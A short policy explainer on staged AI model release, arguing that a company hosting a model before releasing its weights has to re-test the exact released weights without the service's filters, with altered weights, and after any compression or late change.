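NIST's draft suggests that developers consider offering a model through a hosted service before releasing its weights, a form of the staged release that the UK AI Security Institute also recommends. A company that does this still has to test the model twice, because tests of the hosted service and tests of the released weights measure different things.

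A company that hosts a model and plans to release its weights should test the hosted service with whatever customers can send, including any wording and any system message, prefill or other setting the service accepts. These tests keep the filter on, and the company can count on closing accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Before releasing the weights, it has to repeat the tests without the filter or the limits on settings, and then with altered weights. A year of trouble-free hosting would be little evidence of safety under these conditions, since no customer could have tried them.

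The hosted stage improves the second round of tests because the company will have seen which harmful requests people send and which tricks they use, and can add both to them. If customers kept asking for fake invoices and the original test set had none, the first results were probably too reassuring.

The second round also has to use the exact weights the company will release. Moonshot, for instance, filtered cyber material out of the training of the open-weight version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so results from an unfiltered build would not have applied to it. A company might also release a compressed copy, and compression can change how often a model refuses. If the company changes the weights after the second round, even to fix a problem the tests found, it should rerun the affected tests before release.
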